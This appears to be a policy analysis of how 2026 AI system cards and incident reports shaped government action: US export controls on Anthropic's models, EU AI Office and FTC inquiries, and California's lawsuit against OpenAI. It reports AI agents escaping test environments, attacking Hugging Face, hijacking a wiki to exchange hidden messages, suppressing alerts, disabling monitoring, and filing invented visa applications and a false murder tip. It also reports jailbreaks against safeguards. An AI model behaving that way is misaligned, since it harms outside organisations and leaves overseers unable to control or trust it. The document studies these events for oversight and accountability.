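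But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they covered only the examples that Amazon had found. Officials could reasonably have worried that a method that worked on easy tasks would lead to one that worked on harder tasks. The model behind the filters, Mythos 5, was far more capable than Opus 4.8. In a test of exploiting flaws in Firefox, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

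Opinion outside the administration was divided. Steptoe reports that Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, agreed with the administration and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the across-the-board restriction "highly questionable". Security leaders headed by Alex Stamos argued in an open letter that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it".

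### What the system card had already disclosed

Officials could have learned from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), rather than from Amazon, that people could get round some of Fable 5's safeguards. The card, published on launch day, described breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

The card says those safeguards use a probe to monitor the model's internal activity. The probe passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. If it is blocked, Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces. Anthropic expected this system to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but did not expect it to be perfectly robust.

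AISI's results in the card were less reassuring. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to take several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. AISI was still testing when Anthropic released the model. AISI cautioned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because its testers had to adapt their methods to a new kind of task.

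Another tester, Trajectory Labs, found a jailbreak that exploited a vulnerability in Firefox. The tester needed five days to adapt the method to the launch version of the safeguards, and it attacked Opus 4.8 behind very similar filters rather than Fable 5 itself.

Other results supported Anthropic's confidence. A public competition drew about 100,000 attempts on the same Opus 4.8 set-up, and only two succeeded, each on a single, relatively simple task. None of the 2,000 attempts in a private competition on Fable 5 succeeded. Anthropic acknowledged that contestants had no direct programming access to the model, so they could not run highly automated attacks. Its own automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.

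The card therefore described a jailbreak that seems at least as serious as the one Amazon found, if Anthropic's account of Amazon's work is accurate. This is hard to reconcile with the company's statement of 12 June, which described the jailbreaks disclosed to it as benign or minor and as giving no help specific to Mythos. Anthropic might answer that AISI had not shown the jailbroken model doing anything that weaker models could not. Even so, someone who read only the statement would have had a more favourable view of the safeguards than someone who read the card.

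Anthropic had also rated the risk of misuse lower than the government did. It put Mythos 5 in the lower of its two tiers for hacking risk, which covers models that give meaningful help with known techniques but still need people to carry out large operations. It added the extra safeguards anyway because the model had scored so highly.

### What the order rested on

The system card was almost certainly not decisive. It had been public since 9 June, and officials had reportedly tested and cleared Fable 5 before then, but they acted only after Amazon's warning. Without the card, they would still have had that warning and their own test results. The card may have added to their alarm by describing what Mythos 5 could do without safeguards, though they could have learned this from their own tests.

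The order was most likely based on Amazon's report. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces it to information that Jassy passed on from an Amazon researcher, and Anthropic gives a similar account. Amazon is a developer with a published safety framework, but it gave this information to the government privately. On this account, the order depended on one developer's findings about another's model, and the public could not read the findings or the government's assessment of them.

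Explanations for the order differ. Three days after it was issued, Hoefer (2026) pointed out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the government had not published its letter and that most of what people knew came second-hand from parties with a stake in the dispute. One security researcher who had seen the work thought it was defensive research, not a jailbreak. A single-source report suggested that officials were partly worried about a China-linked group gaining access to Mythos, but Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it.

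Fortune (2026) reported on 13 June that some people also saw the order as further punishment for Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's contract terms. It quoted a post by Defense Department head Pete Hegseth that encouraged this reading, in which he said "every passing day" proved his department right to have thrown Anthropic out. But the Commerce Department issued the order, so his post is weak evidence of the motives behind it.

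When an agency withholds its reasons for a decision, the conditions it sets for reversing the decision can indicate those reasons. The government worked with Anthropic on a filter for the behaviour in Amazon's report, then lifted the controls. This is consistent with the jailbreak being the main concern, because such a filter would have done little about a foreign group that already had access to Mythos 5.

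The choice of legal tool is weaker evidence of why officials issued the order. A restriction based on nationality fits a fear of foreign access better than a fear of jailbreaks, which Americans can use too, but officials may have chosen export controls because they could impose them within hours. The dates are more useful because they show that the card alone did not prompt the order. Amazon's report was probably the basis for the order, but the dates and conditions cannot rule out a classified warning.

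### The terms of the return

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. His letter removed the licence requirement for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable 5 the next day.

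Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, a filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding than before. Anthropic added that CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's summary of a government assessment. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were so strong, it is unclear why the government had to remove the model from the market while Anthropic improved them.

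The department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic's own list includes giving government partners early access to models that are more capable in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. The company will also notify officials about significant jailbreaks, share its reports on malicious use before publishing them, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments continue earlier work with the government.

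These terms give officials more evidence about Anthropic's models, but most of it will reach them before the public sees it, if the public ever does. A later system card may contain little that officials don't already know. It will be harder to show that officials relied on the card, even if it contains the facts that persuaded them.

The government's decision also seems to have influenced what Anthropic publishes, including its system cards. Anthropic has since proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, partly to help developers and governments discuss them in consistent terms. The draft criteria were how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. In its September system card, Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. A government that adopted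 the scale would be judging developers by a standard they had helped to write.

Other developers were also affected. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, OpenAI had to give the government a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before releasing them widely in July.

### Mythos Preview and the June executive order

President Trump's executive order on voluntary government access to new models came shortly before the export controls. Anthropic dates it to 2 June and gives its title as Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. Anthropic also says section 2(d) sets up a clearinghouse through which agencies handle software vulnerabilities.

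Mythos Preview may well have prompted the order, since a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities is a natural response to a model that finds so many of them. Anthropic had claimed that the model could find severe vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. This alarmed regulators around the world, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable*.

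Anthropic's account of its own role supports this connection. On 30 June, the company wrote that it had worked closely with the government over the previous ten weeks as officials developed the approach in the order. By that account, the work began in the second half of April, about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The company dealt with the White House's cyber and science offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies. But Anthropic had an interest in presenting itself as a partner of the government, especially on the day the controls ended.

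None of this shows that the Mythos Preview system card shaped the order. Officials could talk to Anthropic directly and read AISI's published tests, and some government bodies were among the first to get the model. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview without a system card, the White House would still have known that the model could find and exploit software flaws on its own.

The answer is less clear if we suppose that Anthropic had disclosed nothing and given no briefings or access to the model. The government might then have learned much later what Mythos Preview could do. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Mythos Preview on one of AISI's simulated networks, so the White House would probably have faced the same problem before long. Anthropic's openness may have brought the order forward by weeks or months, but it is harder to argue that the order depended on it.

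The evidence that the system card influenced financial authorities is even weaker. The Treasury's talks with Anthropic show that the department took an interest in the policy, and banks had their own reasons to worry about a model that could find flaws in their software. But neither fact shows that a financial authority relied on the system card or took a particular step because of it. A supervisory notice or minutes citing one of Anthropic's test results would be better evidence.

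The executive order also had little bearing on what happened to Fable 5. Ten days after the date Anthropic gives for the order, the Commerce Department used a separate, compulsory power to restrict access to the model.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names its leaders as director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office. The announcement followed an accord in which six companies agreed to voluntary safety standards. Within a week, the Force was responding to a disclosure from Anthropic.

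Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October that a model it was testing had submitted visa applications through the department's public website, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026). Of the 20 applications, 19 were from August and one was from May. The department did not process any of them, and the model had not broken into its systems.

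Anthropic also published a report on these and other incidents, without naming the agencies involved. In one, a model could not use the practice version of a government form, so it found the real website and submitted the form there. In another, on 18 July, a model came across a site for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted an invented tip. A spam filter caught it before detectives saw it. Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

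PJ Media dates the 19 visa applications to August 2025, while HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates them to August 2026. They would have gone unreported for more than a year if the first date is right, and for about two months if the second is.

The Force responded on 9 October by telling AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent a repeat, a process it called "not optional". It added that it would not tolerate late reports or inadequate repairs. Clayton demanded that Anthropic be immediately and fully transparent with everyone affected and the public, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*.

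The administration did not specify a penalty, and UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* points out that it also did not explain how it would check whether companies complied. Its statement was therefore closer to a public warning than to a regulation, but after the events of June, a company would have good reason to take that warning seriously.

The demand covers much less serious incidents than California's SB 53 does. A false visa application that nobody processed would almost certainly not be a critical safety incident under that law. The Force also wants reports immediately. Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police, which would have met SB 53's usual 15-day deadline if the law had applied, but probably would not have met the Force's demand.

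Anthropic's disclosure clearly triggered the statement, and there is a good case that it was decisive. The State Department learned of the visa applications from Anthropic, which had found most of the incidents by searching its own records. If the company had told nobody, the Force would have had no applications to respond to. Officials might well have demanded incident reports eventually because of the attack on Hugging Face, but for a different reason and probably on a different date.

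The effect of the published report is harder to separate from that of the private notices. The State Department supplied the number of visa applications, and Anthropic's report did not name the department. The Force could have issued the same statement from the private notices alone. The report mainly showed the public what kind of behaviour the officials were objecting to.

Anthropic went beyond these demands in one way. It had already cut off live internet access for some high-risk tests, and it extended this to all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. There is a risk that other companies will learn not to look for such incidents. Anthropic found these because it looked for them, and a public rebuke gives a developer with less thorough records little encouragement to do the same.

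### The dispute with the Defense Department

In February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon wanted contracts that let it use AI models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government had previously reserved such treatment for enemy suppliers, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump directs U.S. agencies to toss Anthropic's AI*. The formal notice in March was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. It was issued under a procurement statute, 10 USC 3252, and applied to work on government contracts, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*.

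One official did cite a published document about Claude to justify the designation. Emil Michael, then the Pentagon's chief technology officer and later one of the Force's leaders, told CNBC that Claude models would "pollute" the supply chain because they had a "different policy preference" built into them. The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain* reports that he pointed to Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic trains the model to follow. Michael argued that these values could leave soldiers with ineffective weapons and body armour.

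The constitution was probably not decisive in the designation, since the disagreement over the contract is enough to explain it. The Pentagon had been prepared to use Claude if Anthropic accepted its terms, even though Anthropic would have trained the model on the same values either way. According to thezvi, the Pentagon had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude, which it probably would not have done if it thought the model's values made it useless to soldiers.

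Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and Michael's interview also doesn't show whether the government made this argument there. In a television interview, officials may give reasons they came up with after the decision. A court filing that quoted the constitution, or an internal memo written before the designation, would be much better evidence that the document influenced the decision.

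Anthropic has also described the proceedings in the registration statement for its planned stock-market listing. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*, the company warned investors there that its public positions on AI policy could lead government bodies to target it selectively. This warning about business risks supports Anthropic's view of the dispute as retaliation, but it does not prove why the Pentagon acted.

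A federal court in northern California reached a similar conclusion, according to a brief entry in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which lists a summary judgment of 27 August ruling that the designation was unlawful retaliation. If the entry is accurate, the court did not accept that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic simply to protect its supply chain, and Michael's remarks about the constitution would be a poor explanation of why the Pentagon acted.

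## Regulators' inquiries in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Office and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand records that a developer has chosen not to publish. Both made such demands of OpenAI and Anthropic in the second half of 2026, after the companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The AI Office was checking compliance with the AI Act, which sets specific duties for AI developers. The FTC has a more general power to act against unfair or deceptive practices that affect consumers.

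### From a request for information to a fine

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Until then, officials depended on what companies offered them. In May, OpenAI volunteered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no agreement on access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Next Web reports that Anthropic agreed to share the model in June. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of the news service Agence Europe.

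The Commission usually starts with a request for information under Article 91 of the Act, asking a provider for documents and anything else it needs to check compliance. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission can send a request without having found any breach.

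Accounts differ on what happens to a provider that doesn't answer. The Next Web quotes Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, as saying that refusing a request is "finable on its own". But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission would first send a second request, and could fine a provider that ignored that too. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that the AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information". That wording fits Euractiv's account better, because under separate rules for some AI systems, companies don't have to answer a simple request, though they can be fined for a misleading answer.

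If a provider's answers are not good enough, the Commission can run its own evaluation of the model under Article 92. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how. The Commission can demand the model's weights and source code, access to the computers that host it, and every level of access the provider's own staff have. It can also make the provider turn off any logging that would show what the evaluators did. These powers go well beyond what AISI or METR has had by agreement, and the Commission could get test results without relying on a system card.

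The European Commission may appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. When it judges their independence, it must consider whether they had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Evaluators such as METR might therefore struggle to qualify, because they depend on agreements with developers for access to unreleased models.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The provider can also ask to see the evidence in the file. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings, for example by keeping a model off the EU market on the basis of a preliminary finding. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Swiss financial site cash.ch.

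### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests in late August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Euractiv reported the requests on 26 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, posted about them on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 August, which may explain the later date.

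Some requests concerned safety and others copyright. Virkkunen said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received the safety questions and about 20 received the copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. But Euractiv and Mondaq report that the copyright requests alone went to more than 30 companies. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* gives more than 30 as the total, which agrees better with Virkkunen's figures.

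The AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training data. In the copyright cases, the Commission wrote to companies because they had not published this summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

The safety requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. On security, Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission mainly wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model. She later added the question of whether models run in environments they cannot escape, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The companies received guidance on how an external evaluation should work.

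Some of these questions concern details that developers often leave out of their public documents, such as the terms on which outsiders test their models. The AI Office may now learn more from the companies' answers, which are not public.

In August, Virkkunen would not name the recipients. She told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every provider because it had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. On 1 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission was "in close contact" with OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. A reader of both statements could have concluded that neither company had received a request.

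*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 14 October 2026) reports that AI companies had received requests from EU regulators. Virkkunen discussed the requests in a speech in Dublin that day but did not name the companies. TVN24 reports that she has since confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

A request for information comes before any formal proceedings, although Euronews describes the EU as "investigating" the two companies. Mätzler's article of 2 December covers how providers should handle such requests. There is no public record of a decision to open proceedings, an order to change or withdraw a model, or a fine under these rules.

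### What the companies' documents lacked

Euronews also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily provided documents, and that the AI Office sent its requests because it judged the documents insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) and Constantin repeat this claim, though Constantin notes that her outlet, The Next Web, had not verified it. They do not give the AI Office's reasons, and no official has publicly explained what was missing.

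It isn't clear which documents the AI Office meant. Bot Mutiny refers to documents that the companies "voluntarily disclosed", which could mean their published incident reports. Constantin writes that the companies had "handed over" documents, which sounds more like private submissions. Both companies had briefed the Commission by 31 July, according to a Reuters story in The Financial Express.

If the AI Office wrote to both companies on 24 August, it had OpenAI's short July notice, Anthropic's account of 30 July, and anything the companies had provided privately. It cannot have been judging the published versions of OpenAI's technical report or the investigation by METR and Redwood, which came out two days later.

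This assumes that the two companies received their requests in August. The Italian technology site Punto Informatico suggests a later date by reporting that the AI Office acted on advice from the Commission's scientific panel, which met on 9 October. But Virkkunen told the panel that day that the first requests had already gone out, and the topics she listed in Dublin match those she had described in August.

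Most of the AI Office's questions are about a company's normal practice, such as how it secures its models and works with outside evaluators. An incident report explains one failure in detail and may contain little about these subjects. The AI Office may therefore have found the documents insufficient without finding anything false in them.

Regnier has been more specific about another incident, in which OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. OpenAI filed an incident report on this with the Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Regnier said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take. He would not say when OpenAI filed the report. The takeover happened in the spring, and the AI Act requires companies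 to report serious incidents without undue delay, so the filing date could determine whether OpenAI complied.

### Whether the AI Act covers models in testing

A company may not have broken the AI Act even if its account was inadequate. Article 2(8) exempts testing done before a model reaches the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack therefore probably falls outside the Act's incident-reporting rules. Constantin reports that other lawyers have also argued that the exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. They have a good argument, since nearly all of the agents involved ran on an internal prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release.

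A Commission official gave a different interpretation in Punto Informatico. The official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

This interpretation avoids the odd result that a developer could escape responsibility for a model's attack on outsiders because it had not yet put the model on sale. But the Commission would need to show why the exemption ends when a test goes wrong. It would also need evidence of an effect on the EU market. Hugging Face is an American company, although developers around the world use its platform. According to Punto Informatico, the dispute could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

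The Commission also has a narrower argument, based on the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, pointed out that this model is available in Europe and that OpenAI must secure it and report serious incidents. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market during the attack, OpenAI could hardly describe all of the activity as pre-release testing. But only a small share of the agents ran on this model, and OpenAI could reply that the exercise was still part of a research project on a different one.

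The AI Office can question OpenAI and Anthropic without resolving this dispute, because both companies sell models in Europe and it can ask how they secure and monitor those models. The dispute would matter much more if the Commission tried to fine either company over the July incidents. Timing would then be another difficulty, because the attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, almost three weeks before the Commission gained the power to impose fines under these rules.

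### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The FTC then sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for documents or testimony that an agency can make before any lawsuit. PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy* dates the demands to 14 October and reports that each ran to more than 50 pages.

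The FTC asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports, citing an unnamed source who spoke to Axios, that the agency plans to question the companies' top executives and to send demands to third parties later.

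Neither CBS News nor Engadget names the third parties. METR would be an obvious choice, because its investigators read the messages and transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. The FTC could then compare OpenAI's account with evidence from outsiders who had seen some of the original records. METR's evidence would be incomplete, however, because OpenAI excluded its own safeguards and response from the investigation.

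The FTC appears to be considering both deception and unfairness, the two kinds of conduct that it can sue over. A practice may be unfair if a company fails to take reasonable precautions, and the FTC has used this argument against companies that did not secure consumers' data. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, a major question is whether OpenAI and Anthropic took reasonable precautions to protect users from unpredictable behaviour by their models.

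OpenAI acknowledged in its incident reports that its staff had missed warning signs in May and June, which could help the FTC argue that the company should have acted sooner. But the agency would also have to connect the incidents to consumers. The known victims were organisations, and the agents were in internal tests, not serving customers.

In September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that lead to hacks should be liable for any harm, according to The News International. He was describing what he thinks the law should achieve, and the FTC would still have to fit any case within its existing powers.

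The other possibility is deception, in which a company misleads consumers about its product. The FTC would compare what the company claimed about safety with what its staff knew. In an earlier inquiry into ChatGPT, the agency asked OpenAI for all its public "representations or disclosures" about the limitations and risks of its products, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. These would include system cards.

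In such a case, if a company had described a safeguard as reliable in its system card when internal tests had shown otherwise, the FTC could use the card as evidence of deception. A card that disclosed the safeguard's weaknesses would give the company a defence. For example, Anthropic acknowledged in its card for Fable 5 that the model's cybersecurity safeguards could be broken, so the FTC would struggle to prove that the company had promised perfect protection.

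As of 1 October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Its demands two weeks later were a way to collect evidence. The public record contains no FTC complaint, order or fine over these incidents, though the latest accounts of the inquiry date from mid-October.

### What prompted the inquiries

The FTC has not publicly given a reason for its inquiry. As background, the Associated Press and Keith both mentioned the companies' disclosures of hacking and a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the industry should slow down. The FTC did not confirm that either had prompted the inquiry.

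The inquiry could have begun before or after OpenAI's July notice, so it is unclear from the timing whether that notice, the company's first incident report, prompted it. CBS News reports that the inquiry began in the summer. According to the Associated Press, the New York Post, which broke the story at the end of September, reported that the inquiry had been under way for months.

There is better evidence that incident reports triggered part of the October demands. The FTC asked for documents about safety incidents, and the public knew about several of these, such as the breaches by Anthropic's models, only because the companies had disclosed them. Without Anthropic's disclosure, the FTC would probably have had no reason to ask about those breaches, but it might still have sent the company a demand about other matters.

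Commission officials have been more open about their reasons. Virkkunen said there had been several incidents in which developers could not control their own services, according to TVN24. Her examples included incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators, as well as at OpenAI and Anthropic. She also saw a risk that competition would lead companies to release products without enough testing. The Commission's page on its scientific panel confirms that the October meeting dealt with models escaping their developers' control.

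She gave less weight to executives' warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. According to cash.ch, she said they might be part of the companies' marketing, and added that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. She did not present the warnings as the reason for the requests.

The AI Office would probably have sent requests to leading developers even without the incidents. It had just gained the power to enforce duties on security and external evaluation. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that researchers and campaigners had also urged the Commission to use its powers early. The incidents may have affected when the Office sent the requests and what it asked about containment. If Euronews is right that the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed a review of their documents,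 those documents also helped to trigger the requests.

### Whether enforcement discourages disclosure

Investigating companies over failures they reported themselves could discourage disclosure. Anthropic found its breaches by searching its own records, published the results, and later received a demand from the FTC. A developer that never checked its records would have had nothing to report. Other companies could respond by searching less thoroughly or by having lawyers remove useful details from their reports, and nobody could measure the loss because the missing incidents would remain unknown.

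An inquiry could also reduce outside evaluators' access. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood access to tens of thousands of messages and files. If the FTC demands METR's records, another developer might refuse to let evaluators see so much. The investigators were already worried about discouraging developers from inviting outside evaluators.

One objection to voluntary reports is that they leave the public too dependent on the company's own account. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance complained in July that almost everything known about the Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI, the company responsible for it. Later disclosures supported this concern by showing that OpenAI's July notice had left out the warning signs its staff had missed. A regulator with access to internal records can find such omissions without waiting for the company to admit them.

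Another reply is that providers of the most capable models are legally required to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and concealing one is also risky. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has set up a tool for whistleblowers, so an employee could reveal what the company left out. But this reply is much weaker for incidents in testing. If Küsters is right about the exemption, the AI Act did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, and a regulator that investigates because of the report makes voluntary reporting less attractive. If the Commission is right, OpenAI had to report the attack anyway.

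Regulators can reduce the problem by asking every major developer the same questions. The AI Office did this to some extent when it wrote to about 10 companies, so a developer could not avoid the request by keeping quiet. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that regulators should focus on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. The FTC's inquiry also covers other companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic are the only known recipients of the October demands.

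A regulator could also promise lighter penalties for companies that report promptly and fully. Mondaq lists the nature, gravity and duration of a violation as the factors that determine a fine under the AI Act, but not whether the company reported it. A Commission official did promise a "constructive dialogue" with providers. However, campaigners told the Commission that its credibility depended on using penalties where appropriate. A company that expected leniency whenever it reported an incident would also have less reason to prevent the next one.

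So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to disclose incidents. In late September, a month after the AI Office's first requests, OpenAI reported that its models had unexpectedly interacted with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Anthropic disclosed the false visa applications on 8 October, about a week after the FTC confirmed its inquiry. But both cases involved government websites, so the companies may have feared that officials would find out anyway. Incidents that nobody else could detect will better show whether the companies are still willing to disclose, especially if reporting them would mean admitting that their own staff missed the warning signs.

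## Lawsuits that quote developers' own documents

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, went further than the FTC or the AI Office and sued OpenAI over how it tests its AI agents. The state makes the allegations in its complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, "based on information and belief", meaning it has grounds for them but does not claim first-hand knowledge. OpenAI can dispute them, and no judge has tested them.

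Much of the evidence came from OpenAI. The state argues that the company's disclosures after the attack on Hugging Face show that its earlier safety assurances were misleading.

### From a letter to a lawsuit

A group of states wrote to OpenAI on 4 August, less than three weeks after the attack ended. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) demanded all materials on how the company discovered the intrusion, its internal investigation, its public statements and the "pre-release model" involved. OpenAI had used the phrase "pre-release model" in its own notice of 21 July. The letter also cites Hugging Face's technical timeline and a Reuters article in which sources said that OpenAI had not noticed the attack for a week, so OpenAI's notice is one of several things that could have prompted the letter.

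California announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. By then the inquiry also covered other cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). About a week before the subpoena, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with federal government websites. That disclosure may have encouraged Attorney General Bonta to ask for more evidence, but his office did not give it as a reason.

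CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that OpenAI said at the time that it looked forward to providing information. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI handed over little more than public information, blog posts that the state calls "self-serving", and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders about some of the incidents. The state did not accept the public material as a substitute for internal records.

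### Where the evidence came from

The complaint's opening paragraphs do not cite sources, but most of the main allegations can be matched to something OpenAI or others had disclosed. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) identifies two more OpenAI publications that Bonta used.

| Allegation | Where the facts appeared |
|---|---|
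| Hundreds of agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI's incident reports, Hugging Face's own account, and the investigation by METR and Redwood |
| OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped | OpenAI's incident report of August |
| Agents used inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | OpenAI's report of early October |
| Models become harder to supervise as they become more capable | OpenAI's research report of early November |
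| Agents made similar attacks on other organisations | Findings by OpenAI and third parties |
| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | OpenAI's statement to the Attorney General's Office |

OpenAI published the October and November reports while California was already investigating it. Someone at the company presumably knew at the time that the reports could end up in a lawsuit.

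In its opening paragraphs, the state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", without naming the Preparedness Framework or a system card. Those policies could be the framework or rules that the company has never published. Bonta has to show that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, and a system card that reports strong hacking skills would be good evidence of what it knew. The state also objects that OpenAI removes safeguards during its experiments. OpenAI can answer that developers need to do this to find out what a model can do, though that would not explain why the agents could reach the internet.

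The most important allegation that did not come from a published document is that there were more than 80 losses of control. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state contrasts this figure with the 27 incidents OpenAI had disclosed publicly, which would leave more than 50 unknown to the public. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) adds that the total is also higher than the number outside researchers have found, and that OpenAI has told the state little about the rest.

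Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", but the 80 were not necessarily all attacks of that kind. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported these incidents itself and that nobody has separately confirmed they were all cyberattacks. Some may have involved an agent that briefly reached a website it should not have. OpenAI may also have counted incidents differently in its public reports and in its answer to the state, so comparing the two is useful mainly as a reason to demand the full list.

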